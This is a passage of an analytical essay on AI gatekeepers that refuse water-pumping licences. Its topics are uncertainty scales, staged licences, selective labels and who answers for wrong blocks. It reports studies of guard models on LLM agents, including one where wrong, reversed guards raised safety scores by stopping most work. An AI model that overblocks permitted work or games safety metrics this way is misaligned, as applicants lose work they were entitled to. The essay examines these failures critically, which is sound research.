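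One objection is that a network may contain information that it does not put into words. Bengio and colleagues reply that the design makes the network express its reasoning as written statements, each with its own probability, and that training penalises statements whose probabilities are inconsistent with one another. They concede that this solves only part of the problem. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for a podcast in 2026, reports that critics doubt the design would be so solid in practice and worry that it could arrive too late to matter because other AI is advancing so fast. Bengio answers that it need not cost more than present designs and that developers could build it in stages.

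Even if the argument succeeds, it covers only dishonest gatekeepers, not mistaken ones. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest errors caused by too little data or computing power, and they judge safety by the probabilities that the available data support, not by what is true. An honest network with the authority's data might also give the clay a 5 per cent chance and be wrong. Bengio and colleagues also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. In the vaccine trial, withholding an answer carries its own risks, and they say such cases need a separate analysis.

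The written statements might be the most useful part of the design for a refused party. The system could show the factory that its estimate depended on the statement "there is a layer of clay under the valley", and the probability it gave that statement, so the factory would know where to drill to check it.

### Tests on AI agents

Predictive guardrails for AI agents already exist, at least in research. The agents are language models that use software tools or control a simulated robot. Before an agent acts, another model predicts the consequences and may block the action. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, using four language models on office work and household tasks. They ran each agent without predictions, with predictions it could ask for and was free to ignore, and with a guard that checked its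 actions and blocked those rated too risky.

The results for office work, on a scale from 0 to 100, were as follows.

| Agent's model | Safety without predictions | Safety with a blocking guard | Task completion without predictions | Task completion with a blocking guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
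| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The blocking guard made all four agents safer at office work, but three of them completed less of it. Optional predictions helped much less, and two of the agents became slightly less safe with them. In the household tasks, the blocking guard raised the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe from 20 to 33 per cent for Gemini, but lowered it for the other three agents. The guard also used a lot of computation, as agents with it processed 6.3 times as much text as unguarded agents in the office tasks and 3.2 times as much in the household tasks.

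Zhao and colleagues then compared seven models' predictions with recorded runs. Several models caught a much smaller share of the risky actions when predicting more than one step ahead, although the drop was fairly small for a few. Overall accuracy often stayed high because most actions were harmless, so a model could score well while missing many of the risky ones. An authority buying a gatekeeper should therefore ask what share of real dangers it catches and how many of its warnings are false.

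The longest forecasts in this test concerned the sixth action in a sequence, counting the current one. The horizons are therefore task steps, not years. The decline after the first step is a reason for caution about longer forecasts, but it doesn't measure how well any model projects an aquifer or a climate.

In one part of the study, the researchers corrupted the predictions given to one agent, Qwen3.5-27B. When they replaced the guard's explanations with irrelevant text, the safety score rose by 3.5 points and task completion fell by 10.5. They left the guard's original judgements of whether each action was risky unchanged, which may be why safety did not suffer. When they also reversed those judgements, so that risky actions looked safe and safe ones looked risky, the safety score rose to 90.1 and task completion fell to 13.7.

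This is probably because an agent that gets little done breaks few rules. A safety score that counts only violations therefore improves when a guard stops work, even if the guard is wrong about which work is dangerous. A water authority would make the same mistake if it judged its gatekeeper only by the number of aquifers that failed under its licences. It would also have to count the refused projects and try to estimate how many were harmless.

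Accurate predictions did not solve the problem either. In another version, the researchers ran each action in a separate copy of the software environment and told the agent the actual result. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions, because a step harmless in itself could still lead to a violation later.

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a small, specialised network in place of a language model. The network keeps a running summary of what the agent has done and estimates both the immediate danger and the danger building up over several steps. It can therefore detect when an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared folder and then creates a public link, although each step looks routine. Each check takes 25 milliseconds, and the guard can pass an action, hold it or block it. On recorded runs that ended badly after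 many steps, it intervened before the first hazardous action 96 per cent of the time. In live tests it kept only 73 per cent of runs safe, but it preserved 90 per cent of the agents' usefulness, the best balance of any guard in the comparison.

A gatekeeper can also correct an action instead of refusing or holding it. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2026) points out that refusing to act is not always safe, for example when an AI is driving a car. The paper's guard replaces a risky action with a safer one. In simulated driving and online shopping, it steered agents away from collisions and bankruptcy while they still did their tasks well. The stop line in the licence case is this kind of correction.

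Lin and colleagues set their guard's thresholds by running it on many tasks known to have ended safely and measuring how often it raised a false alarm. This is a good way to estimate how many false blocks a threshold will cause, and anyone who installs a guard on a software agent can repeat it within days. A water authority couldn't do the same for 30-year licences, because it would need a large collection of them that had already ended.

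## What conditions should a contested projection meet before it can block?

A 30-year refusal based on a contested projection needs stronger evidence than a short or partial restriction does. Even without a record of expired licences for tuning its AI gatekeeper, a water authority can limit which restrictions a projection can justify, based on how good the evidence is, how much is at stake and how soon a mistake would be noticed.

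### The IPCC's two scales

The IPCC asks its authors to describe uncertainty on two scales, defined in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). One is likelihood, the probability of an outcome, expressed in fixed terms.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
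| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Confidence describes how well founded a finding is, on five levels from very low to very high. Authors judge it by the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and by how far the evidence and the experts agree. It is not a probability, so software should not convert "medium confidence" into 50 per cent. Authors also should not use "about as likely as not" to mean that the likelihood is unknown.

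The two scales can qualify the same finding. In 2013 the IPCC judged with medium confidence that climate sensitivity was very unlikely to exceed 6°C. It put the chance at no more than 10 per cent, but the evidence was only moderately strong. A likelihood given without a confidence level implies high or very high confidence, so a gatekeeper that recorded "very unlikely" but dropped "medium confidence" would make the finding look stronger than it is.

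The likelihood terms are also too coarse for many thresholds. "Very unlikely" covers everything up to 10 per cent, so the water authority cannot use it to tell whether the aquifer's chance of failing is above or below 8 per cent. Authors also do not always use the terms the same way. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, notes criticism that the IPCC applied its scales inconsistently in that report and had not updated them since 2010.

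### Higher stakes, wider ranges

Most decision rules treat large and small gambles alike if the odds and the ratio of gain to loss are the same. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2017), in *Climate Change Assessments*, compare building a nuclear plant near a town with riding a bus without a ticket. Both carry a small, imprecise chance of a bad result, but it seems reasonable to want a better-founded probability before building the plant.

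In 2013 Brian Hill proposed a rule that allows for this difference, now called the confidence approach. An authority would apply it in four steps:

1. The modellers give several ranges for the probability of harm, each containing the one before. They can be more confident in a wider range because it claims less.
2. The board rates how much is at stake.
3. The board looks up how much confidence its standing policy requires for stakes of that size. Hill calls this policy "cautiousness".
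4. The board takes the narrowest range that offers enough confidence and applies a decision rule to it, such as the worst-case rule for a set of probabilities.

Bradley and colleagues illustrate the first step with invented figures that fit the IPCC's finding on climate sensitivity. In their example, the chance of a value above 6°C is at most 10 per cent with medium confidence and at most 20 per cent with high confidence. A town planning a drainage ditch that it could easily enlarge might use the 10 per cent figure, while a town planning a dam might use the 20 per cent figure.

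For the aquifer, the modellers could attach confidence levels to the earlier ranges of weights for Model E.

| Confidence | Weight for Model E | Chance that the aquifer fails | Decision if the highest figure must be below 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 6.3% | Allow |
| Medium | 2% to 8% | 5.2% to 7.4% | Allow |
| High | 1% to 20% | 4.9% to 11.6% | Refuse |

If the board requires high confidence when hundreds of millions of pounds are at stake, it refuses the factory. Suppose a farm wants a licence worth £40,000, its pumping could cause £500,000 of damage to a small, separate aquifer, and the models give the same estimates as for the factory. The farm's break-even probability is also 8 per cent, but the board might require only medium confidence and grant the licence. A factory could exploit this lower requirement by splitting its project into many small applications, so the board should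 rate the stakes by the total pumping from each aquifer.

Roussos, Bradley and Frigg (2021), in *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, apply the confidence approach to hurricane insurance. Insurers told them that managers who distrust the average of the hurricane models multiply it by some factor. In a simplified example with ten models, the weighted average gives a 0.72 per cent chance that a hurricane will strike Fort Lauderdale in a given year, and the insurer must charge at least $5,720 for $100,000 of cover. Doubling the probability to be safe raises that minimum to $6,440. The confidence approach, with medium confidence, uses 0.76 per cent and gives $5,760. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how much an arbitrary safety factor can add to the price.

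Under a worst-case rule that treats refusal as safe, demanding more confidence makes refusal easier, even though it seems to protect the refused party from weak evidence. More confidence requires a wider range, which is more likely to include a figure above the threshold. The vaccine trial shows why this is dangerous when refusal also leads to deaths.

The authority could instead require as much confidence for a refusal as for a licence. It would grant the full licence only if the whole range was below 8 per cent, and refuse only if it was all above. The factory's high-confidence range, 4.9 to 11.6 per cent, supports neither decision, so the authority would have reason to look for an option between them. The confidence approach permits this change of rule, since Roussos and colleagues use the worst-case rule mainly for its simplicity.

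### Who sets the confidence level?

Someone still has to decide how much confidence each decision needs, as Bradley and colleagues accept. The IPCC doesn't specify what is at stake in a decision or how cautious to be, and Bradley and colleagues think it is right not to, because both depend on the values of the people affected. Roussos and colleagues suggest that public and political debate could set the required level of confidence for policy decisions.

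As in Jeffrey's division of labour, the modellers say which weights they can defend, and the board says how sure it needs to be. If the board publishes its policy before it sees applications, it cannot quietly raise the standard for one unpopular factory. It can still exaggerate the stakes, but the factory can dispute its account of them without knowing hydrology.

The modellers' part is harder to defend because they must explain why a weight of up to 20 per cent for Model E counts as high confidence, rather than 15 or 30. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a critique of the proposal, argues that nobody has a principled way to rank probability distributions that rest on different starting assumptions but fit the same evidence. For most climate variables, scientists do not even have a full set of distributions to rank. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill answered criticism of this kind in *Navigating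 confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* (2025). They deny that their proposal depends on one particular procedure, and add that the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report used a version of the disputed procedure.

That reply shows that experts can produce such rankings, but not that two teams would produce the same one. Bradley and colleagues themselves say the approach needs a common scale, so that "high confidence" means the same thing to every group. Until there is one, the authority could at least adopt a precaution from Mastrandrea and colleagues, who warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. Each modeller would write down the weights they could defend before the group discussed them, and the authority would publish the spread of those weights.

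If nobody can rank the models at all, the approach gives little guidance. Roussos and colleagues would then assign only low confidence even to the widest range the models produce, which for the aquifer is 2 to 40 per cent. A decision that needed high confidence would require a still wider range, in the extreme from 0 to 100 per cent. Under the worst-case rule, a range that wide would block almost anything.

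The philosopher John Broome would avoid the problem by keeping the expected-value rule and making the best estimates possible. For the factory, that means using 6.3 per cent and granting the licence. This is reasonable if the authority must choose between a 30-year licence and none, with no time to learn more, but less persuasive if it can grant something smaller and learn from the results.

### A licence in stages

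Adaptive pathways are plans that commit to a first step and set out in advance what to do if conditions change. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) presents a method for making them and tries it on water management in the Rhine delta. Planners work out the conditions under which each action would stop meeting its goal, called its "adaptation tipping point". They then use many scenarios to estimate when those conditions might arrive, which gives the action a "sell-by date". A map resembling a metro map shows which other actions remain available at that point.

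The estimated date only has to be roughly right, for example 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest. Planners choose quantities to monitor, called "signposts", and the values at which they will act, called "triggers". People who disagree about when the water level will fall can still agree on what to do if it does.

For the factory, the first step could be a five-year licence, with triggers like these.

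| Signpost | Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Water level in the wells | 2 metres below today's level | The factory halves its pumping |
| Water level in the wells | 4 metres below today's level | The factory stops pumping |
| Height of the land surface | Sinking beyond the normal seasonal range | The factory stops while the authority drills for compacting clay |
| Farmers' pumping | 20% more than the models assumed | The authority reruns the models |
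| End of year five | No trigger reached | The factory may apply for a longer licence |

Unlike the fixed triggers on the Colorado River, these include one that changes the analysis and one that can relax the restriction.

But staging fails if the harm appears too late. Suppose each year of full pumping eventually lowers the water level by half a metre, and lasting damage begins at 6 metres below today's level. For simplicity, ignore the 2-metre trigger. If the wells respond after one year, the level reaches the 4-metre trigger in year nine. The factory stops pumping, the level falls another half metre, and the aquifer survives. If the wells respond after eight years, the first licence expires before they show any decline. The level reaches the trigger in year 16, by which time the factory has pumped enough to eventually lower it by 8 metres.

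With these numbers, the 4-metre trigger works only if the delay is no more than four years. A higher trigger could allow for a longer delay, but if the delay is 12 years or more, no water-level trigger can work, because the damage can no longer be prevented by the time the wells show any fall. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) makes the same point about risks that governments can reduce only at the time of exposure, although the effects surface ten or 20 years later. In such cases the authority has to decide based on the models, perhaps by allowing only as much pumping as the aquifer could withstand under every model.

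Staging may also fail for financial or political reasons. A bank may refuse to lend for a factory that could lose its water after five years. If the factory opens, the authority may hesitate to close it because people would lose their jobs.

There is little evidence on how well staged plans turn out over decades. Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation*, examined 238 papers and found that the method was moving from theory into practice, though long-term planning and funding remained difficult. Two of the reviewers had helped to develop the method. Ten years is also too short to test a plan meant to last 50 or 100 years.

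### The European Commission's conditions

The Commission's communication sets conditions for any measure that rests on the precautionary principle. It is guidance and does not change European law, but it was meant to prevent governments from using precaution as an excuse for protectionism, a risk similar to that of an authority using a model as an excuse. The measure should be:

- proportional to the level of protection that the government has chosen;
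- non-discriminatory, so that it treats comparable situations alike;
- consistent with measures already taken in similar areas where the data are complete;
- based on the benefits and costs of both acting and not acting;
- subject to review in the light of new scientific data;
- capable of assigning responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

Proportionality would help the factory most. The Commission says that governments should consider less restrictive measures that protect equally well, such as provisional limits or tighter controls, though a total ban is sometimes the only possible response. Like Steel's efficiency test, this favours the stop line over a refusal if both protect the aquifer equally well. The neighbours could also rely on the communication, because the Commission asks governments to take account of a credible scientific minority. The authority therefore could not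 dismiss Model E just because its projection differs from the other four.

Because the Commission wrote these conditions for officials, an automated block needs some additions, starting with an expiry date. The Commission ties review to the progress of science rather than to the calendar, which makes sense when officials follow the research, but a gatekeeper may keep applying an old projection until somebody stops it. If the block renews automatically, the expiry date is useless, but if it lapses because an official forgot about it, the aquifer may be harmed. One solution is to let blocks lapse when the harm would be reversible, and otherwise to require a new decision before the expiry date.

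The authority should also name an official who is responsible for the block, can lift it, and must keep its evidence up to date. The notice of refusal should specify what evidence would lift the block, and the factory should be able to afford to produce it. For example, the evidence could be drilling results that show no layer of clay at six agreed sites. The Commission allows governments to make companies produce such evidence, but only case by case where the law does not already require prior approval.

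Finally, a person should decide on any refusal whose effects are severe or irreversible, including effects on the refused party. A refusal that closes a plant or ends a vaccine trial may be impossible to undo. The Commission calls the choice of an acceptable risk "an eminently political responsibility", which a software supplier does not have.

The authority could combine these conditions with the confidence approach by giving its gatekeeper graded powers over large licences.

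| High-confidence range for the chance of failure | What the gatekeeper may do alone | What the named official may do |
|---|---|---|
| All below 8% | Grant the licence | Review a sample of licences |
| Partly above 8% | Hold the application for up to 60 days and request data | Grant a staged licence, or refuse for up to five years if harm would show too late |
| All above 8% | Hold the application for up to 60 days | Refuse for up to five years |

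For a small licence, the authority could let the gatekeeper refuse on its own, provided the applicant can quickly get a person to look at the case.

### The case against conditions

Meeting these conditions takes time and staff. If the gatekeeper handles 1,000 applications a year and holds 200 of them, and each held application takes an official two days, the authority needs about two more full-time officials. If it doesn't hire them, the existing staff will probably sign whatever the software recommends. The conditions can also delay urgent protection. When ash is drifting towards an airport, there is no time for a report on costs and benefits. This is a good argument for letting a gatekeeper impose a short hold before the other conditions are met, but a weak one for letting the hold become permanent.

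Regular reviews also give the stronger side more chances to win. A factory that renews a five-year licence for 30 years goes through five renewals. If the authority has a 90 per cent chance of resisting pressure to weaken the triggers at each renewal, it has a 59 per cent chance of resisting at all five. The factory has a large stake in the result and can pay for lawyers and hydrologists, while each farm has a small stake and may stop attending. A refusal that expires every five years has the same weakness, because the factory needs to win only once and the aquifer may not recover. The authority can reduce this risk if it changes a trigger or lifts a refusal early only when there is new evidence of the kind it named at the start.

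The objection about deterrence is harder to answer. A company that expects a firm refusal has a reason to choose a safer site or design a factory that recycles its water. If it expects a staged licence instead, it may build the cheaper factory and count on the authority being reluctant to shut it down. The authority could require an upfront deposit large enough to cover closing the wells and finding the neighbours another water supply for a few years. But a £40 million project could not afford a deposit that would cover a £500 million loss. A firm refusal may therefore still be the better deterrent where the damage would be permanent and slow to appear.

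## Who answers for a wrong block, and how would anyone know?

After a firm refusal protects the aquifer, nobody can check whether the aquifer needed protecting. The factory's operators may have good reason to think that somebody made a mistake and still be unable to prove it from the outcome.

### Half of the record is missing

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A "label" is the recorded outcome of a case, and the decision-makers' choices determine which cases get one. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the example of bail, where a court only learns whether a defendant would fail to appear if a judge releases them.

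Suppose the water authority's gatekeeper handles 1,000 applications for one-year pumping permits and refuses 200. Of the 800 permits it grants, 16 (2 per cent) lead to damage to a neighbour's well. The authority's records would be the same whether 5 per cent of the refused applicants would have done damage, which would make 190 of the refusals false blocks, or half of them would have, which would make 100 false.

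The outcomes of similar applications that officials granted are an unreliable guide to what would have happened if the refused ones had been granted, because officials often know things that the records omit. An official who visits a site and sees cracked ground may refuse the permit without recording why, so the granted applications will be safer than refused ones that look the same on paper. Suppose 100 applications look alike on paper, officials granted 80, and 4 of those led to damage. If officials had granted all 100, the rate of damage could have been anywhere from 4 per cent, if none of the other 20 had led to damage, to 24 per cent, if all of them had.

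*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise obtains only a range when the decision-maker had information that isn't in the record. To get a single figure, researchers have to assume that the recorded facts account for the decisions and that every kind of case had some chance of approval. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the second assumption is rarely reasonable, because people never approve the cases they find obviously dangerous. No official would let a factory pump beside a city's only well, so there are no outcomes to show how dangerous that is.

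### Forecasts that defeat themselves

A published forecast can also change the behaviour it depends on. Suppose an epidemic would put 1,000 people in hospital if nobody reacted, but people take more care when the forecast is worse, so that there are 6 fewer real admissions for every 10 forecast. A forecast of 1,000 then leads to 400 admissions. It looks far too high, although it was right about what would have happened if nobody had reacted.

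The forecasters could allow for the reaction and publish a forecast of 625 admissions. That would prevent 375 admissions and leave 625, so the forecast would be accurate, but 225 more people would end up in hospital. An agency that judged its forecasters only by their accuracy would reward the worse result.

Researchers can partly correct for this by measuring how people behaved and rerunning the model with that behaviour. If the AI refuses, the factory never pumps, so they have no such behaviour to measure.

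### What an authority can still test

The authority can score its gatekeeper on predictions that can be checked soon, such as next year's water levels. If the gatekeeper gives each of 200 wells a 10 per cent chance of falling below a given level, about 20 should fall below it. If 40 do, the gatekeeper is probably underestimating the risk, unless one drought affected them all. A good score on these predictions would not show whether the gatekeeper is right about compacting clay.

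A second test relies on some officials being stricter than others. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, calls it contraction. Suppose officials receive applications at random. Out of every 100, a strict official grants 70, of which 5 do damage, and a lenient one grants 90. Researchers take the lenient official's 90 and have the model refuse the 20 it considers riskiest. If only 3 of the remaining 70 did damage, the model has done better than the strict official with the same number of refusals.

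Contraction cannot assess the 10 applications that even the lenient official refused. It also requires officials who differ in leniency, and a gatekeeper that applies one threshold to every case removes those differences. An authority should therefore run the comparison before automating the decisions, or leave some cases to officials who decide without seeing the software's answer.

The most direct test is to approve a random share of borderline refusals. Suppose the gatekeeper refuses 500 small one-year permits because it estimates the risk at slightly above 8 per cent, and the authority grants 50 of them by lottery. If 3 of the 50 cause damage, the estimated risk is 6 per cent, but with so few cases the true risk could plausibly be from 1 to 17 per cent. Four years of lotteries with similar results would narrow the range to about 3 to 10 per cent, which still includes 8 per cent.

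A lottery imposes a risk on neighbours who did not agree to it, so it is defensible only where any damage would be small and reversible and the authority would pay for it. A lottery cannot settle the factory's case, because the factory's effects would take 30 years to appear and might be permanent.

The authority should compare the rate of damage in the lottery with its threshold, not count the refusals that turned out to be unnecessary. If a gatekeeper correctly refuses every action with a 10 per cent risk of damage, nine in ten of those refusals will turn out to be unnecessary.

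### Why officials may prefer to refuse

An official will rarely have to explain refusing a licence, but may have to explain a disaster if they grant one. In the licence case, a missed harm is 11.5 times as bad for society as a false block, which gives the threshold of 8 per cent. If the official expects 50 times as much trouble from a missed harm as from a false block, their personal threshold is 1 in 51, or just under 2 per cent. They would then refuse the factory even if they believed Model A, the most reassuring of the five models.

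Software developers face a similar choice. The philosopher and programmer Andreas Matthias describes a system for diagnosing lung cancer whose makers designed it to avoid missing cancers, even though this meant more false alarms. That bias is sensible when a doctor can follow up a false alarm with another test. No equivalent test exists for a factory that an AI has blocked, so a similar bias in the AI could go unnoticed for much longer.

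The best-known trial of people who assessed a natural hazard seems to justify this caution at first sight.

### The L'Aquila trial

For months in early 2009, small tremors shook the Italian town of L'Aquila, and an official commission on major risks met to assess the danger. A week after the meeting, on 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

Prosecutors charged six scientists and Bernardo De Bernardinis, then deputy head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, with manslaughter, alleging that they had negligently played down the risk of an earthquake. Many people abroad mistakenly believed the scientists were on trial for failing to predict the earthquake, which nobody knows how to do. According to Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal*, prosecutors said reassuring statements by De Bernardinis had persuaded residents to sleep indoors on the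 night it struck.

In October 2012, a court in L'Aquila convicted all seven and sentenced them to six years in prison. The judge found their assessment superficial and inadequate (*Italian Court Acquits Six Convicted Seismologists*, Skeptical Inquirer, 2016) and said he was not punishing them for failing to predict the earthquake. International scientific bodies condemned the verdict and warned that the threat of prosecution could deter scientists from advising governments.

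On 10 November 2014, an appeals court cleared the six scientists. It upheld part of the case against De Bernardinis but cut his sentence to two years, suspended. IFLScience reports evidence that some victims had planned to leave their homes but changed their minds after hearing him. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that residents outside the court shouted "shame". In November 2015, Italy's highest court made the six acquittals final and upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

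The only conviction that was upheld was therefore that of the official who reassured the public. His superior, Guido Bertolaso, had arranged the meeting. Rosen (2014) describes a wiretap in which Bertolaso called the meeting a "media move" to calm people. The wiretap also implicated him in spreading the idea that the tremors were making the town safer by releasing energy. A court acquitted Bertolaso in 2016.

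### Officials also get blamed for overreacting

Officials do not always find caution safer. Before the L'Aquila earthquake, they were under pressure to prevent panic. The authorities had accused Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician who predicted earthquakes from radon gas, of spreading alarm. Reassuring the public became a cause for regret only after people died.

Officials in other fields have faced consequences for acting on a danger that did not materialise. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a strain of swine flu that never spread. It stopped the programme after some recipients developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis, and the head of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job. During the volcanic ash crisis of 2010, airlines forced regulators to abandon the ban on flying through any ash within days.

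In these cases the harm from caution was quick and visible, and it fell on people who knew they had been harmed and could complain. A company that is refused permission for a factory can also complain, but the people it would have employed do not know that they would have been hired. The bias towards refusal is therefore probably strongest when the applicant is small and the benefits are spread across many people, and it may reverse when the applicant is a large company. An authority should not assume that its officials or its software always err towards caution.

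### Who decided what

Suppose the factory obtains the authority's file and finds that the modellers estimated 6.3 per cent, below the threshold of 8. But a software update had restored the equal weights, so the gatekeeper used 12.2 per cent and recommended refusal, and an official signed the refusal.

| Party | What it controlled | What it might have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Model builder | The five models and the evidence for their weights | Why nobody drilled to check for clay |
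| Authority's board | The threshold and the decision to automate | Why it counted refusal as costing nothing |
| Software developer | How the program combines the estimates | Why an update changed the weights |
| Operator (the licensing department) | Testing, monitoring and input data | Why it installed the update without testing it |
| Official who signed | The last check before the refusal | Why they did not notice two different estimates |

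The developer made the most obvious mistake, but the refusal would not have happened if the department had tested the update or the official had read the file. Each of the three can therefore point to someone else who could have prevented it.

In *AI and Responsibility*, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener rejects this excuse. He argues that a person is morally answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. His example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. It would be callous of the driver to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what he did, even if he deserves no blame. Kiener adds that a larger number of contributors does not reduce each one's responsibility.

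Kiener's view also applies to a factory that needs permits from two agencies and is wrongly refused by both. Either agency could say that its own refusal made no difference. On his view, both caused the outcome and both must answer for it.

A supplier whose contract asks only for software that protects aquifers could still argue that it had no duty to guard against false blocks. The authority can prevent this by writing that duty into the contract, along with a test for it, such as the lottery.

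Kiener accepts that holding so many people answerable causes practical difficulties. A small applicant cannot pursue five parties, each with its own lawyers and records. It makes sense for the authority to answer to the applicant for the whole decision and then settle with its modellers and suppliers, because it chose them and can demand their records.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly answer for what a learning machine does. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they know about and can control. Normally a manufacturer answers for a machine that does not work as specified, and an operator answers for how they use one that does. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the manufacturer changes its behaviour in ways neither party can predict. Matthias concludes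 that holding either of them responsible would be unjust, and that society cannot realistically give up such machines.

One of his examples resembles a false block. A lift that learns from traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually minimise average waiting times, but it could not have foreseen this delay.

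Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* sorts views on the responsibility gap into those that deny it exists, those that accept it but see little to worry about, and those that find it worrying. Daniel Tigard denies it in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some gaps are welcome, because people often face choices in which every option wrongs someone, and handing these to a machine can spare them a heavy burden. That is a poor argument for automating licences, because people who lose jobs or water are entitled to know who made the choice, even if the board finds it painful to make.

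Matthias's argument is also weaker for a gatekeeper than for a lift. The makers of his cancer detector could not foresee each false alarm, but they chose to accept more of them and can answer for that choice. A board that sets a threshold can answer for its choice in the same way. Matthias argues that people often cannot supervise a machine because it acts too fast or knows more than they do. This applies less to a gatekeeper, because a decision on a 30-year licence can wait a few weeks and an official can read all five estimates in a minute. A responsibility gap could arise if a gatekeeper kept retraining itself and nobody could reconstruct why it refused a given applicant. The authority can avoid that by freezing the software between tested versions and keeping a copy of each one.

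### The official as a crumple zone

The wrong person can also be held responsible. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the public blames the nearest human operator when an automated system fails, even if that person had little control over it. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation, just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash.

During the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. The control room had no gauge that directly showed the cooling water level, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, but early headlines blamed human error.

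Elish's other main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. At the steepest angles the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, so it sounded again whenever the pilots began to lower the nose. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft.

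A Paris appeals court took a different view on 21 May 2026, when it found Airbus and Air France guilty of corporate manslaughter. Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026) quotes the court as holding them "solely and entirely responsible". Both companies said they would appeal, according to Newsday (2026). Blame can therefore move back to the organisations, but here that took 17 years and a legal fight.

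Elish does not think this happens with every automated system. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians could not see the fault, and by the time the press reported the accidents, investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer. Operators are more likely to be blamed in the days after a publicised disaster, and when they knew something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to correct it.

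A false block produces no such disaster, so an official who signs a wrong refusal is unlikely to become a crumple zone. An official who overrules the gatekeeper and grants a licence may well become one if the aquifer fails, because the file would show that the software had recommended refusal. This gives officials a further reason to sign whatever refusals the software recommends, so the authority should protect those who overrule the software for reasons they wrote down at the time. The authority should also record how long officials spend on each case. If they have three minutes per file, their signatures are weak evidence that anyone checked, and the manager who set the workload should answer for that.

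### Who pays

As of December 2026, the European Union has no liability law specific to AI. The European Commission proposed one in 2022 that would have let courts order AI providers to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that the provider's fault had caused the harm. A committee of the European Parliament called the law premature and unnecessary. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, and said it would consider whether to try again (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025).

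The European Union's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. Manufacturers are liable for defects without proof of negligence. Several companies can each be liable for the full damage, and one that pays can seek contributions from the others. A similar arrangement would suit a refused applicant.

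But the company behind the factory could not use these rules, because only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. The directive excludes data used for professional purposes and property used only for those purposes. According to the preamble, purely economic loss, such as the lost profit from an unbuilt factory, should not by itself trigger liability. The preamble also defines a defect as a lack of safety rather than a lack of fitness for use, so it would be hard to call a gatekeeper defective for refusing everyone, even if that made it useless.

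If the gatekeeper instead approves the pumping and the land sinks, a family whose house cracks could have a claim under the directive against the software's manufacturer. When a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, courts must consider any failure to do so in deciding whether it is defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect or the causal link once the family shows that it is likely, though the manufacturer may rebut this. A farmer could not claim under the directive for damage to wells that serve only the farm.

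Even the family's claim may expire. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. If the aquifer fails in year 15 of the licence, a claim over the original software will usually be too late. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may limit that defence.

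These rules give suppliers a financial reason to prefer false blocks to missed harms. The imbalance comes from the kind of loss each error usually causes. A wrong refusal that injured somebody might still lead to a claim, for example if software cut off the water to a patient on home dialysis, but most refused applicants will lose only money.

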